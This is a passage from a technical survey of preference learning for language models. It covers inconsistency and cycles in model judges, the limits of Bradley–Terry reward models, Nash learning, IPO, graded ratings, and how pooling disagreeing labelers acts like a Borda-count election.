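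The order of the answers affects model judges, language models that compare answers in place of people. In an initial test by Feng and colleagues, reversing the order changed the verdict for 25% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% with Llama 3 8B. Their strongest judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was inconsistent on 7.2% of the easier pairs and 25.0% of the harder ones. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict in both orders in 72% to 76% of comparisons when judging the significance and clarity of research ideas.

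When judges can declare a tie, they can disagree without preferring opposite answers. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two human judges gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they gave opposite preferences only 10% of the time. Most of their disagreements were between a tie and a preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of 821 usable judgments were ties, and a forced choice would have recorded each of them as a win for one answer. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. The project that used the eight-point scale still reduced each rating to a win or a loss before training its reward model.

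### How often choices form cycles

Several studies have counted cycles in the verdicts of model judges. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared trios of models on the prompts of a standard test. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) used long answers to questions, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) used two public preference datasets.

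| Study | Judge | Cases that break transitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama 4 | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 | 15.3% |
| *Pairwise or Pointwise?* | Llama 3 8B | 10.8% |

Chance alone can produce rates like these. Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a labeler who tosses a coin for every pair produces a cycle 25% of the time. A labeler who follows Bradley–Terry, with shares of 73%, 73% and 88%, produces one about 13% of the time when judging each pair once. A rate of 5% to 15% from single judgments is therefore weak evidence against a single scale. The direction of the cycles is more informative. Under Bradley–Terry, a cycle is equally likely to run either way, so no set of scores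 could explain cycles that consistently ran one way more often than the other.

Randomness is less likely to explain Xu and colleagues' results, because they set the judges' sampling randomness to zero and averaged repeated verdicts in both orders. They suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo could not distinguish the answers by quality, so its verdicts reflected biases such as position bias. Feng and colleagues propose another cause, similar to Tversky's, in which a judge applies different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. When each judge first wrote a single set of criteria for the question and applied it to every pair, conflicts between the two orders fell by 16.1% and violations of a consistent ranking by 11.0%. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that step-by-step reasoning made pairwise rankings more accurate but less transitive.

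None of these studies had the same person compare the same three answers many times, which is necessary to measure cycles in human preferences. Feng and colleagues report human ranking violations, but these come from the pooled choices of different students. Premise 1 therefore remains largely untested for human labelers judging language-model answers.

### How a cycle disappears from the scores

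Suppose a labeler compares each pair of three answers 100 times and picks A over B 70 times, B over C 70 times, and C over A 70 times. No mixture of consistent rankings could have these as its true shares, because they add up to 2.1. The sum can be at most 2, since a consistent ranking can include at most two of these three preferences.

Each of the three answers wins 70 of 100 comparisons against one rival and 30 of 100 against the other, for a total of 100 wins out of 200. The best Bradley–Terry fit matches each answer's predicted total wins to its actual total, so it gives all three the same score, as it would if the labeler had no preference among them. It predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, which is off by 20 percentage points each time.

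If A, B and C get equal rewards, training leaves the policy unchanged. If the reference policy writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, so does the trained policy. Yet with this labeler, a policy that always writes C would win 64% of comparisons against the trained policy, counting identical answers as half a win.

Uneven data can also create a ranking where there is none. If the dataset contains three times as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, the best fit puts A about 0.23 above C, and C about 0.23 above B. Both differences contradict the labeler, who usually picks C over A and B over C. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that a fitted reward depends on which answers the dataset contains.

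### The scale as an approximation

A developer can use a single scale as an approximation even if it is sometimes wrong. If cycles are rare and mostly involve answers of similar quality, ranking those answers wrongly does little harm. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo's violations rose from 4.0% to 8.5% as the models it judged became closer in ability, but its verdicts contained no cycles among 20 models when averaged over the whole test. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to every pairing had a rank correlation of 96.4% with a ranking based on human votes, compared with 95.0% for win rates against one fixed model. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found that the median document produced no violations, and that repairing the few cycles hardly improved the overall ranking.

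These results support using a single scale to rank whole models, where errors on different prompts can cancel out. A reward model, however, has to score individual answers to one prompt. During reinforcement learning, those answers all come from the same policy, so they are often close in quality. This resembles the harder test by Feng and colleagues, in which inconsistency was highest. It remains uncertain how much approximating preferences with a single scale harms training.

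### Nash learning from human feedback

For Nash learning, Munos and colleagues train a preference model that reads two answers together instead of scoring each on a single scale. The model estimates P(*y* ≻ *y′*), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers *y* to *y′*. They leave open whether individuals have cyclic preferences, since the pooled choices of consistent people can form cycles too. Kaufmann and colleagues credit Wang and colleagues, also in 2023, with first considering this approach.

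Training becomes a game between two players. Each chooses a policy, both policies answer the same prompt, and a player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. The goal is

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a solution, called a Nash equilibrium. No other policy beats it in more than half of comparisons.

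For the cycle of 70% preferences, the solution is to write each of the three answers a third of the time. Any single answer then beats this policy with probability (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.3)/3 = 0.5. A policy that always wrote A would lose 70% of comparisons to one that always wrote C.

In practice, the method also uses the KL penalty, and the equilibrium then satisfies

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y\succ\pi^{*}\mid x)}{\beta}\right).$$

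This is the earlier formula for the optimal policy, except that an answer's reward is now its chance of beating the policy's own answers, so it changes as the policy changes. If the reference policy writes A, B and C with probabilities 80%, 10% and 10%, and β is 0.1, the equilibrium is about 58%, 8% and 34%. The policy moves towards C because C usually beats A, the most common answer.

At each step, the training algorithm, Nash-MD, raises the probability of answers that tend to be preferred over those from a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. Munos and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with a separate probability for each answer, the policy itself converges to the equilibrium. Many older methods guarantee this only for an average of all past policies, which would take a lot of memory to store for a large model.

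The method requires a second answer to compare each answer with, and a preference model that processes answers in pairs. Ranking *K* answers this way takes on the order of *K*² evaluations, whereas a reward model needs *K*. The method also doesn't give an answer a fixed score on its own. When preferences are cyclic, the solution may be to choose randomly among answers.

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarising posts, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The best version beat an RLHF baseline in 59.8% of comparisons, while a version trained only against itself won 48.9% and one trained only against the initial policy won 14.8%. The researchers say the experiment does not show that either approach is better, since the two relied on different learned models. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) later identified a possible instability in simple self-play and proposed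 a stabilised version with a proof of convergence.

### General preference models

Later preference models represent cycles without processing every pair of answers together. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, the General Preference Model, which turns each answer into a vector. In two dimensions, with vectors of length 1, the log odds of preferring one answer to another can be the sine of the angle between them. If three vectors are spaced 120 degrees apart, each answer is preferred to the next with log odds of 0.87, so it wins about 70% of the time, as in the example. The network processes each answer only once, and comparing the vectors takes little compute.

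This design has trouble when one answer beats every member of a cycle. Huang and colleagues prove that two dimensions can't represent this case, and that no fixed number of dimensions can handle every such cycle. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary Bradley–Terry score to the vectors. On artificial data with three answers in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all, the hybrid learned faster and more accurately than the General Preference Model.

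They also trained all three kinds of model on an existing preference dataset and tested them on RewardBench 2, where the usual task is to pick the best of four answers:

| Preference model, best setting | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General Preference Model | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| Hybrid | 57.63% | 70.95% |

The hybrid beats Bradley–Terry by 1.7 percentage points with the smaller model and by less than one point with the larger. The test mostly designates one best answer, so representing cycles can't help much. Even the small gain may not come from cycles. The theory behind the hybrid requires its vectors to average to zero, but in a trained Gemma model they did not, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may therefore also have captured ordinary ranking information.

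## Whether choice frequencies measure strength of preference

A single comparison records which answer won, but not by how much. Bradley–Terry infers the gap in score between two answers from how often people choose one over the other. The closer the choices are to unanimous, the larger the inferred gap. Premise 2 holds only if nothing besides the gap affects how often people choose each answer.

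### A typing error and a wrong dose

Suppose labelers compare answers to medical questions. In one pair, the answers are identical except for a typing error, and 99% of labelers choose the clean answer. In another pair, one answer gives the wrong dose of a drug. The error is hard to see, so only 60% choose the answer with the correct dose. The fitted gaps are

$$\log\frac{0.99}{0.01}\approx 4.6,\qquad \log\frac{0.60}{0.40}\approx 0.41.$$

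The reward weights the typing error eleven times as heavily as the wrong dose. With β at 1, the optimal policy's odds of writing the clean answer rather than the misspelt one are 99 times the reference policy's. Its odds of giving the correct dose rather than the wrong one are only 1.5 times the reference policy's.

The labelers may not think that spelling matters more than the dose. If 20% of them spot the wrong dose and reject it, while the other 80% see no difference and choose at random, the correct answer wins 60% of the time. How often people make mistakes depends on how hard the judgment is as well as on how much is at stake, but the Bradley–Terry model treats the error rate as depending only on the difference in reward between the two answers.

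Deriving Bradley–Terry from noisy judgments requires assuming that the errors have the same spread for every answer. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) attributes these errors to labelers' personal biases. If the spread varies between pairs, the fitted reward gap between two answers is the true gap divided by the spread for that pair. A true gap of 10 with a spread of 25 gives a fitted gap of 0.4, while a true gap of 1 with a spread of 0.2 gives 5.

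A third comparison could expose the problem. Suppose labelers see three answers to one question: a clean and correct one, one with a typing error, and one with the wrong dose. If the first wins 99% of comparisons against the misspelt answer and 60% against the wrong dose, Bradley–Terry predicts that the wrong dose beats the misspelt answer 98.5% of the time. But the 20% of labelers who notice the wrong dose would choose the misspelt answer, so the actual share would be about 79%. The best fit to all three shares deducts 2.5 from the score for the typing error and 0.7 for the wrong dose, so it still wrongly treats the typing error as worse. If the two errors appear only in answers to different prompts, as they might in a typical dataset, the third comparison is missing and the misleading scores fit the data perfectly.

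Choice frequencies still carry some information about strength. When judges are equally able to evaluate two pairs, they should make fewer mistakes on the pair with the larger gap. The repeat rates in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fit this pattern. Participants were more consistent when they had called an answer "much better", but the sample was small enough that chance could explain the difference. Premise 2 is weakest when the importance of a difference doesn't match how easy it is to detect, as with factual errors that take time or expertise to find.

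### When one answer always wins

When the share of labelers who choose an answer rises from 99% to 99.9%, the fitted reward gap rises from 4.6 to 6.9. At 100%, the best-fitting gap is infinite. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL penalty then cannot keep the trained policy close to the reference policy. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of the preferred answer over the other by exp(gap/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. If the gap is infinite, this factor is infinite for any β, so the policy never produces the losing answer.

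Recorded choices can be unanimous even when people disagree. If labelers choose A over B 80% of the time, three comparisons will all favor A about half the time. Sun and colleagues note that datasets for reward models usually contain only one comparison for each answer, in which case the recorded share is always 0% or 100%.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF handles this problem better than DPO because its reward model fits the data imperfectly. Developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite, so the KL penalty can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection, although developers can still stop training early.

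To demonstrate the problem, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues gave DPO three possible answers and one comparison of each pair, in which A beat B and C, and B beat C. DPO moved all the probability to A at every penalty strength they tried. They also found that DPO drives the probability of an answer with no wins towards zero. They expect this to be common in practice, because many answers appear only once in a small dataset.

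### IPO

The problem comes from using log odds, which have no upper limit. Raising an answer's chance of winning from 98% to 99% adds as much to its log odds as raising it from 50% to 67%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore propose a more general objective,

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

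where μ is the distribution that supplied the answers for comparison and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ is the log odds and choices follow Bradley–Terry, the optimum is the same as for RLHF and DPO. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead sets Ψ(q) = q, so that an answer's reward is its average probability of beating an answer from μ. The gap between two rewards can't exceed 1, and the KL penalty keeps its effect.

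Suppose A always beats B, and both μ and the reference policy produce each answer half the time. If a match between identical answers counts as half a win, A's average win rate is 75% and B's is 25%. The optimal policy writes A with probability σ(0.5/β), which is 62% when β is 1, 73% when β is 0.5 and 99.3% when β is 0.1. DPO's optimal policy writes A every time for all three values of β.

IPO can train directly on recorded comparisons. Let *h* be the increase in the policy's log odds of writing the chosen answer rather than the rejected one, relative to the reference policy:

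$$h=\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}\right].$$

IPO's target for *h* is 1/(2β) because its loss counts each comparison once in each order. The target is 1/β when the comparison is counted as a win for the chosen answer and 0 when it is counted as a loss for the rejected answer, and the total squared error is smallest halfway between the two. Unlike DPO's loss, which keeps falling as *h* grows, IPO's loss rises once *h* passes 1/(2β).

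IPO still derives strength of preference from choice frequency. If a share *q* of labelers choose one answer in a pair, the best value of *h* for that pair is (2q − 1)/(2β). This is 98% of the maximum for the typing error and 20% for the wrong dose, so the typing error counts about five times as much as the dose, instead of eleven times. Bounding the reward reduces the exaggeration, but the choices still contain no information about how much each error matters.

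IPO has further limits. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses how its optimal policy depends on how the compared answers are sampled, because the reward is a win rate against them. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's fixed target for the change in log odds may be too small to reverse the reference policy's ranking of two answers. If the reference policy is 20 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the chosen one, training to the target with a β of 0.5 raises the log odds of the chosen answer from about −3 to −2. The loss is then zero, but the policy still writes the rejected answer about seven times as often as the chosen one.

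*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that the loss controls only the ratio between two answers' probabilities. Both probabilities could fall sharply without changing the ratio, raising the total probability of answers that nobody compared. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' experiments used artificial problems with three or four answers, so they don't show whether IPO works better for language models.

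### How far a wrong error model distorts the reward

No model of human error will be exact, so it matters whether small inaccuracies cause small or large errors in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for rewards inferred from demonstrations, where a program infers a person's goal from how they perform a task.

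Hong and colleagues' negative result applies when the person chooses from a continuous range of actions. For any dataset, they can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close as desired to the assumed model, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward's parameters exceeds half of the largest possible value. The construction changes behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset, and they consider this unlikely in practice.

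They also prove a more reassuring result, that the expected squared error is at most 2/*c* times the average KL divergence between the person's actual behaviour and the assumed model. The constant *c* comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Informally, the condition requires that if somebody already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate never makes them switch.

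Bradley–Terry meets this condition as long as the gaps stay within a fixed range, but *c* shrinks as the gaps grow. For a single pair, *c* is at most q(1 − q), where *q* is the share choosing one answer, so the multiplier 2/*c* is at least 8 for an even split and about 200 for a 99% share. The bound is therefore loosest for the lopsided pairs that produce the largest rewards. For example, if labelers accidentally click the wrong answer 1% of the time, no share can exceed 99% in the long run, and no pair can have a fitted gap above 4.6, however strongly people prefer one answer.

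Hong and colleagues tested simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness in simple navigation tasks, and also used data from ten human players of a lunar-landing game. The learned reward became more accurate as the assumed model got closer to the person's actual behaviour. This supports improving error models, but the wrong dose can still do harm. If the true gap were 10, Bradley–Terry would predict that over 99.99% of labelers choose the correct dose, but only 60% do. The model is therefore far from accurate, and the bound allows a large error.

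### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues reply that many uses don't require accurate gaps between scores. If a developer only wants to identify the best answer, the scores only need to put the answers in the right order. They call this property order consistency and show that both Bradley–Terry and an ordinary binary classifier can achieve it. In more than 12,000 training runs, they found the classifier to be a workable alternative to Bradley–Terry.

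Best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes several answers and a program returns the one with the highest score, depends only on the order of the scores. If all the scores are positive, for example, squaring them changes the gaps between them but not which answer is returned.

However, how whole answers rank can depend on how strong the preferences about their parts are. Suppose a reward model adds up learned penalties for typing errors and wrong doses, and the penalty for typing errors is larger. It still ranks the correct answer first in both of the original pairs. But if every available answer has one fault or the other, it selects an answer with a wrong dose.

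Knowing the order of the answers is also not enough to choose between policies when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one policy always writes a middling answer, while another writes the best answer half the time and the worst the other half. If the worst, middling and best answers score 0, 1 and 3, the second policy has the higher average, 1.5 against 1. If they score 0, 2 and 3, the first policy has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. Reinforcement learning maximizes an average of this kind, so scores that put the answers in the same order can favour different policies.

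*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a similar result for averages over prompts. Two people may agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree about how much each prompt matters. If one policy does better on drug doses and another on spelling, each person may prefer a different policy. A dataset that records only which answer each person prefers is identical for both, so no algorithm can use it to find the right policy for each of them. This wouldn't be a problem if a single policy could give the best answer to every prompt, but a model has limited capacity, and improving some answers may worsen others.

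The KL penalty requires accurate reward gaps between responses, even for one prompt, because ranking the responses doesn't determine how much divergence from the reference policy an improvement is worth. Bradley–Terry infers the size of these gaps from choice frequencies by making an assumption about errors. A developer who rejects that assumption needs another source of information about strength of preference.

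### Ratings and graded comparisons

Developers can ask for strength directly, by having labelers rate each answer separately or say how much better one answer is than another. Ratings could correct the result in the medical example. If half the labelers deduct one point for the typing error, and the 20% who notice the wrong dose deduct four, the average deductions are 0.5 and 0.8 points. Averaging accounts for how many labelers object and how strongly, although it assumes that a point means the same to everyone.

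Ziegler and colleagues abandoned ratings from 1 to 10 because labelers used the scale inconsistently. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) later compared ratings with pairwise choices more directly in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a study at the chip company Nvidia. For each pair of answers, labelers first rated both on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities. They then said whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could not choose a tie, but they could declare both answers invalid.

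The two kinds of judgment largely agreed. The graded preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, though the same labelers gave both in one sitting and may have tried to be consistent. Of the "much better" preferences, 93.4% came with a rating difference of three or four points. Comparisons also picked up distinctions the ratings missed. When two answers had equal helpfulness ratings, labelers still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

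Agreement on the graded comparisons was only moderate at first, with a weighted kappa of 0.489 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgments of each pair, then discarded pairs with wide disagreement or an average that rounded to zero. This raised kappa to 0.878, as expected after removing disagreements. It also removed evidence that premise 2 relies on, because split votes indicate a small gap under Bradley–Terry. Information about strength of preference had to come from the stated grades instead.

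Wang and colleagues tested two ways of adding the grade *m*, which is 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. With Δ as the chosen score minus the rejected score, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta-m),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

The margin loss requires a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss gives a stronger preference more weight, as if a "much better" record appeared three times in the dataset. All the models started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and were tested on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score.

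| Training data and loss | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ratings and comparisons work about equally well if the loss uses all the information labelers provide. The 0.3-point difference between ratings and the scaled loss is too small to favour either. Combining ratings and comparisons did best, and further adjusting the combined model's weights raised the score to 94.1%.

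These scores provide little evidence about whether the reward gaps are accurate, because RewardBench tests only order. Wang and colleagues also used the three comparison losses to train policies with DPO. Information about preference strength made no detectable difference on Arena Hard, a benchmark scored by a model judge. The policies scored 52.8% with the ordinary loss, 52.6% with the margin loss and 52.9% with the scaled loss, each with an uncertainty of about three points.

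The scaled loss would help only partly with the wrong dose. Suppose the 20 of 100 labelers who notice it say "much better", while the other 80 split evenly and say "slightly better". If each judgment counted separately, the weights would be 100 for the correct dose and 40 for the wrong one. The fitted gap would rise from 0.41 to 0.92, still far below the 4.6 for a typing error that everybody calls slight.

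Ratings also give a reward model's scores a fixed meaning. Wang and colleagues' ratings model usually predicts values between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. Their best Bradley–Terry model scored the benchmark's answers from −33.5 to 2.7, and no value on that scale has a fixed meaning. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend ratings models for filtering data by an absolute standard.

### Margins and preferences over preferences

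Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, argue that people are bad at putting a number on the strength of a preference. They propose asking which of two preferences is stronger. A labeler who prefers A to B and C to D might say that the difference between A and B is larger. This means

$$r(A)-r(B)>r(C)-r(D).$$

The training loss pushes the reward gap between A and B above the model's current gap between C and D. The program holds the second gap fixed during each update, since the model could otherwise reduce the loss by reversing its preference between C and D. The two pairs can come from different prompts, so a labeler who notices the wrong dose could say that it matters more than the typing error, which ordinary comparisons of the two pairs can't express.

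Chittepu and colleagues tested the idea with a version of DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset with numerical scores from language models. They used the differences between scores to decide which preference was stronger, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can make such judgments reliably. The results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model depended on how they paired the preferences. When every preference served equally often as the stronger one, accuracy on unseen comparisons was about 8 percentage points above the nearest baseline. When they paired preferences at random, strong preferences had more influence and accuracy was lower, but the gaps the model learned matched the true score differences more closely.

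Chittepu and colleagues also report that raising accuracy on weak preferences at the expense of strong ones can make the policy's answers worse. Accuracy counts every comparison equally, so a reward model can improve its score by getting more comparisons about typing errors right and fewer about doses.

DPO also has a margin, but labelers don't set it. Yang and colleagues interpret the DPO loss as a soft ranking rule in which each pair's target margin depends on the reference policy and can be negative. Their alternative adds constraints that keep the effective margin from falling below zero. These constraints preserve the direction of each preference but add no information about its strength.

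*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the reward model's single score with a probability for each step on a bounded rating scale. It also adds labels that classify answers as good, normal or bad, and trains the model to concentrate its probabilities in the matching part of the scale. Across three benchmarks, these labels raised average accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points, depending on model size.

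## What a single score means when labelers disagree

When developers fit one reward model to comparisons from many people, the Bradley–Terry formula treats any difference between labelers as random error around a common scale. This assumes that such a scale exists (premise 3).

### How often labelers agree

Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four texts and measured how often two people picked the same one. Random picks would match 25% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of choices. They agreed with the hired labelers on only 38% of choices among happy continuations and 46% of choices among summaries, although the labelers had written instructions and about 100 example comparisons.

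Low agreement alone doesn't rule out that labelers share one set of scores. Suppose they do, and each labeler picks the best of four texts with probability 0.76 and each of the other three with probability 0.08. Two labelers then make the same choice 60% of the time. If the probability of picking the best text falls to 0.56, with the other three still equally likely, they match 38% of the time. The texts in this task were often very similar, so random error could account for much of the disagreement. Showing that labelers want different things requires some evidence of why they chose differently.

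Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for such evidence in two datasets where several labelers judged each pair. They counted a pair as diverging when labelers favoured opposite answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them by likely cause, allowing several causes per pair.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
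|---|---|---|
| Labelers per pair | 4 | 3–5 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs where each answer had a labeler who clearly preferred it | 11% | 15% |
| Agreement (weighted kappa) | 0.268 | 0.389 |
| *Causes among sampled diverging pairs:* | | |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53, and labelers disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than labelers' mistakes.

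However, the researchers inferred these reasons from the texts, not from the labelers' own explanations, and agreed only moderately with one another about the causes (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). A difference in length is easy to see, so a reader may attribute a careless choice to it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that some judgments may come from people with no underlying preference. The exact share of genuine disagreement is therefore uncertain, but carelessness probably doesn't explain every pair in which labelers clearly preferred opposite responses.

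### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B with a score gap of 2, and the other 40% prefer B with a gap of 4. Each person follows Bradley–Terry exactly. People in the majority choose A with probability σ(2) = 0.881, and people in the minority choose it with probability σ(−4) = 0.018. The pooled share for A is

$$0.6\times 0.881+0.4\times 0.018=0.536.$$

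A reward model fitted to these choices scores A about 0.14 above B. But B's average utility is 0.4 higher, since 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4. With β at 1, training on the pooled reward raises the odds of writing A rather than B by 15%, while training on average utility would cut them by a third.

The two results differ because the logistic function flattens out. Doubling a person's gap from 2 to 4 only raises the chance that they choose their favourite from 88% to 98%, so a strong preference counts for little more than a mild one.

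Averaging the gaps assumes that a gap of 1 means the same for everyone. Bradley–Terry doesn't guarantee this, because it measures each person's gaps relative to their own inconsistency. Suppose 60% of labelers favour A by a gap of 2 and 40% favour B by a gap of 4. If everyone is equally inconsistent, the average gap is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, in favour of B. If the minority's errors are half as large as the majority's, their gap of 4 is worth 2 in the majority's units, and the average gap is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = +0.4, in favour of A. The choices are identical in both cases, so they can't show which answer has the higher average utility.

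Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that even if everyone's units are the same, no deterministic algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited comparisons. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the labeler's identity. In their example, a college admissions chatbot learns from its users, most of whom come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often, which helps most users slightly but badly harms the few who need the money.

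Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify a case in which pooling gives the right order. If people's deviations from the average utility are independent between answers and follow the same distribution for every answer, the fitted scores rank answers by average utility, apart from some unusual distributions. Disagreements about length break the independence condition, because somebody who likes a long answer more than average probably likes a short one less than average.

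### Pooled fitting as an election

When labelers disagree, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove. This voting rule takes its name from the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Here, an answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the answers in the set 𝒜:

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}P(a\succ b).$$

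If every pair appears equally often and the reward model can give each answer any score, the best fit ranks answers by their total wins. This is because the best fit makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, so it must also have more actual wins.

Suppose 60 people rank A over B over C, 40 people rank B over C over A, and each person judges every pair once without error. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, for 120 wins in total. B gets 40 wins against A and 100 against C, for 140 in total. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although a majority prefers A to both B and C.

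Labelers can sometimes change the result by lying. Suppose 55 people rank A over B over C, and 45 rank B over A over C. If everyone is honest, A gets 155 pairwise wins and B gets 145. If the 45 pretend to prefer C to A, A's total drops to 110 and B comes first. Hired labelers have little reason to do this, but users with a stake in a chatbot's answers might.

### How the choice of pairs affects the ranking

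If some answers appear more often than others, the average in the Borda count gives more weight to wins against the common ones. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how little it takes to change the ranking. In their example, half the people belong to each of two types, with these rewards for three answers:

| Answer | First type | Second type | Average |
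|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the pooled choices, Y beats X in 50.2% of comparisons, but X beats Z in 57% and Y beats Z in only 52%. Y gets the highest score when Z makes up 2% of the answers sampled for comparison, but X gets it when Z makes up 4%. More data wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited comparisons. If everyone had the same rewards, the mix of answers would not affect the ranking.

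Shirali and colleagues also estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys, treating groups of respondents as types. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136. For half of the affected questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough. The comparisons were simulated and used survey options rather than answers from a language model. But developers of language models also decide which answers labelers see, usually without considering how this affects the ranking.

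Borda count can also rank first an answer that few people like much. Suppose a third of people value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value the short summary at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The rest value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The medium summary has the lowest average utility, 1 against 1.33 for each of the others, but it ranks first because it wins 50.3% of comparisons with each of them.

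### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a training method can lose when people disagree. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and assume that the user chooses *x* over *y* with probability σ(k(u(x) − u(y))), where *k* sets how decisive users are. When *k* is 5, a user comparing answers with utilities 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

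A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio

$$\frac{\text{highest average utility that any allowed policy could reach}}{\text{average utility of the policy that the method produces}},$$

where the worst case covers all possible populations of users and the number of comparisons grows without limit. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best policy.

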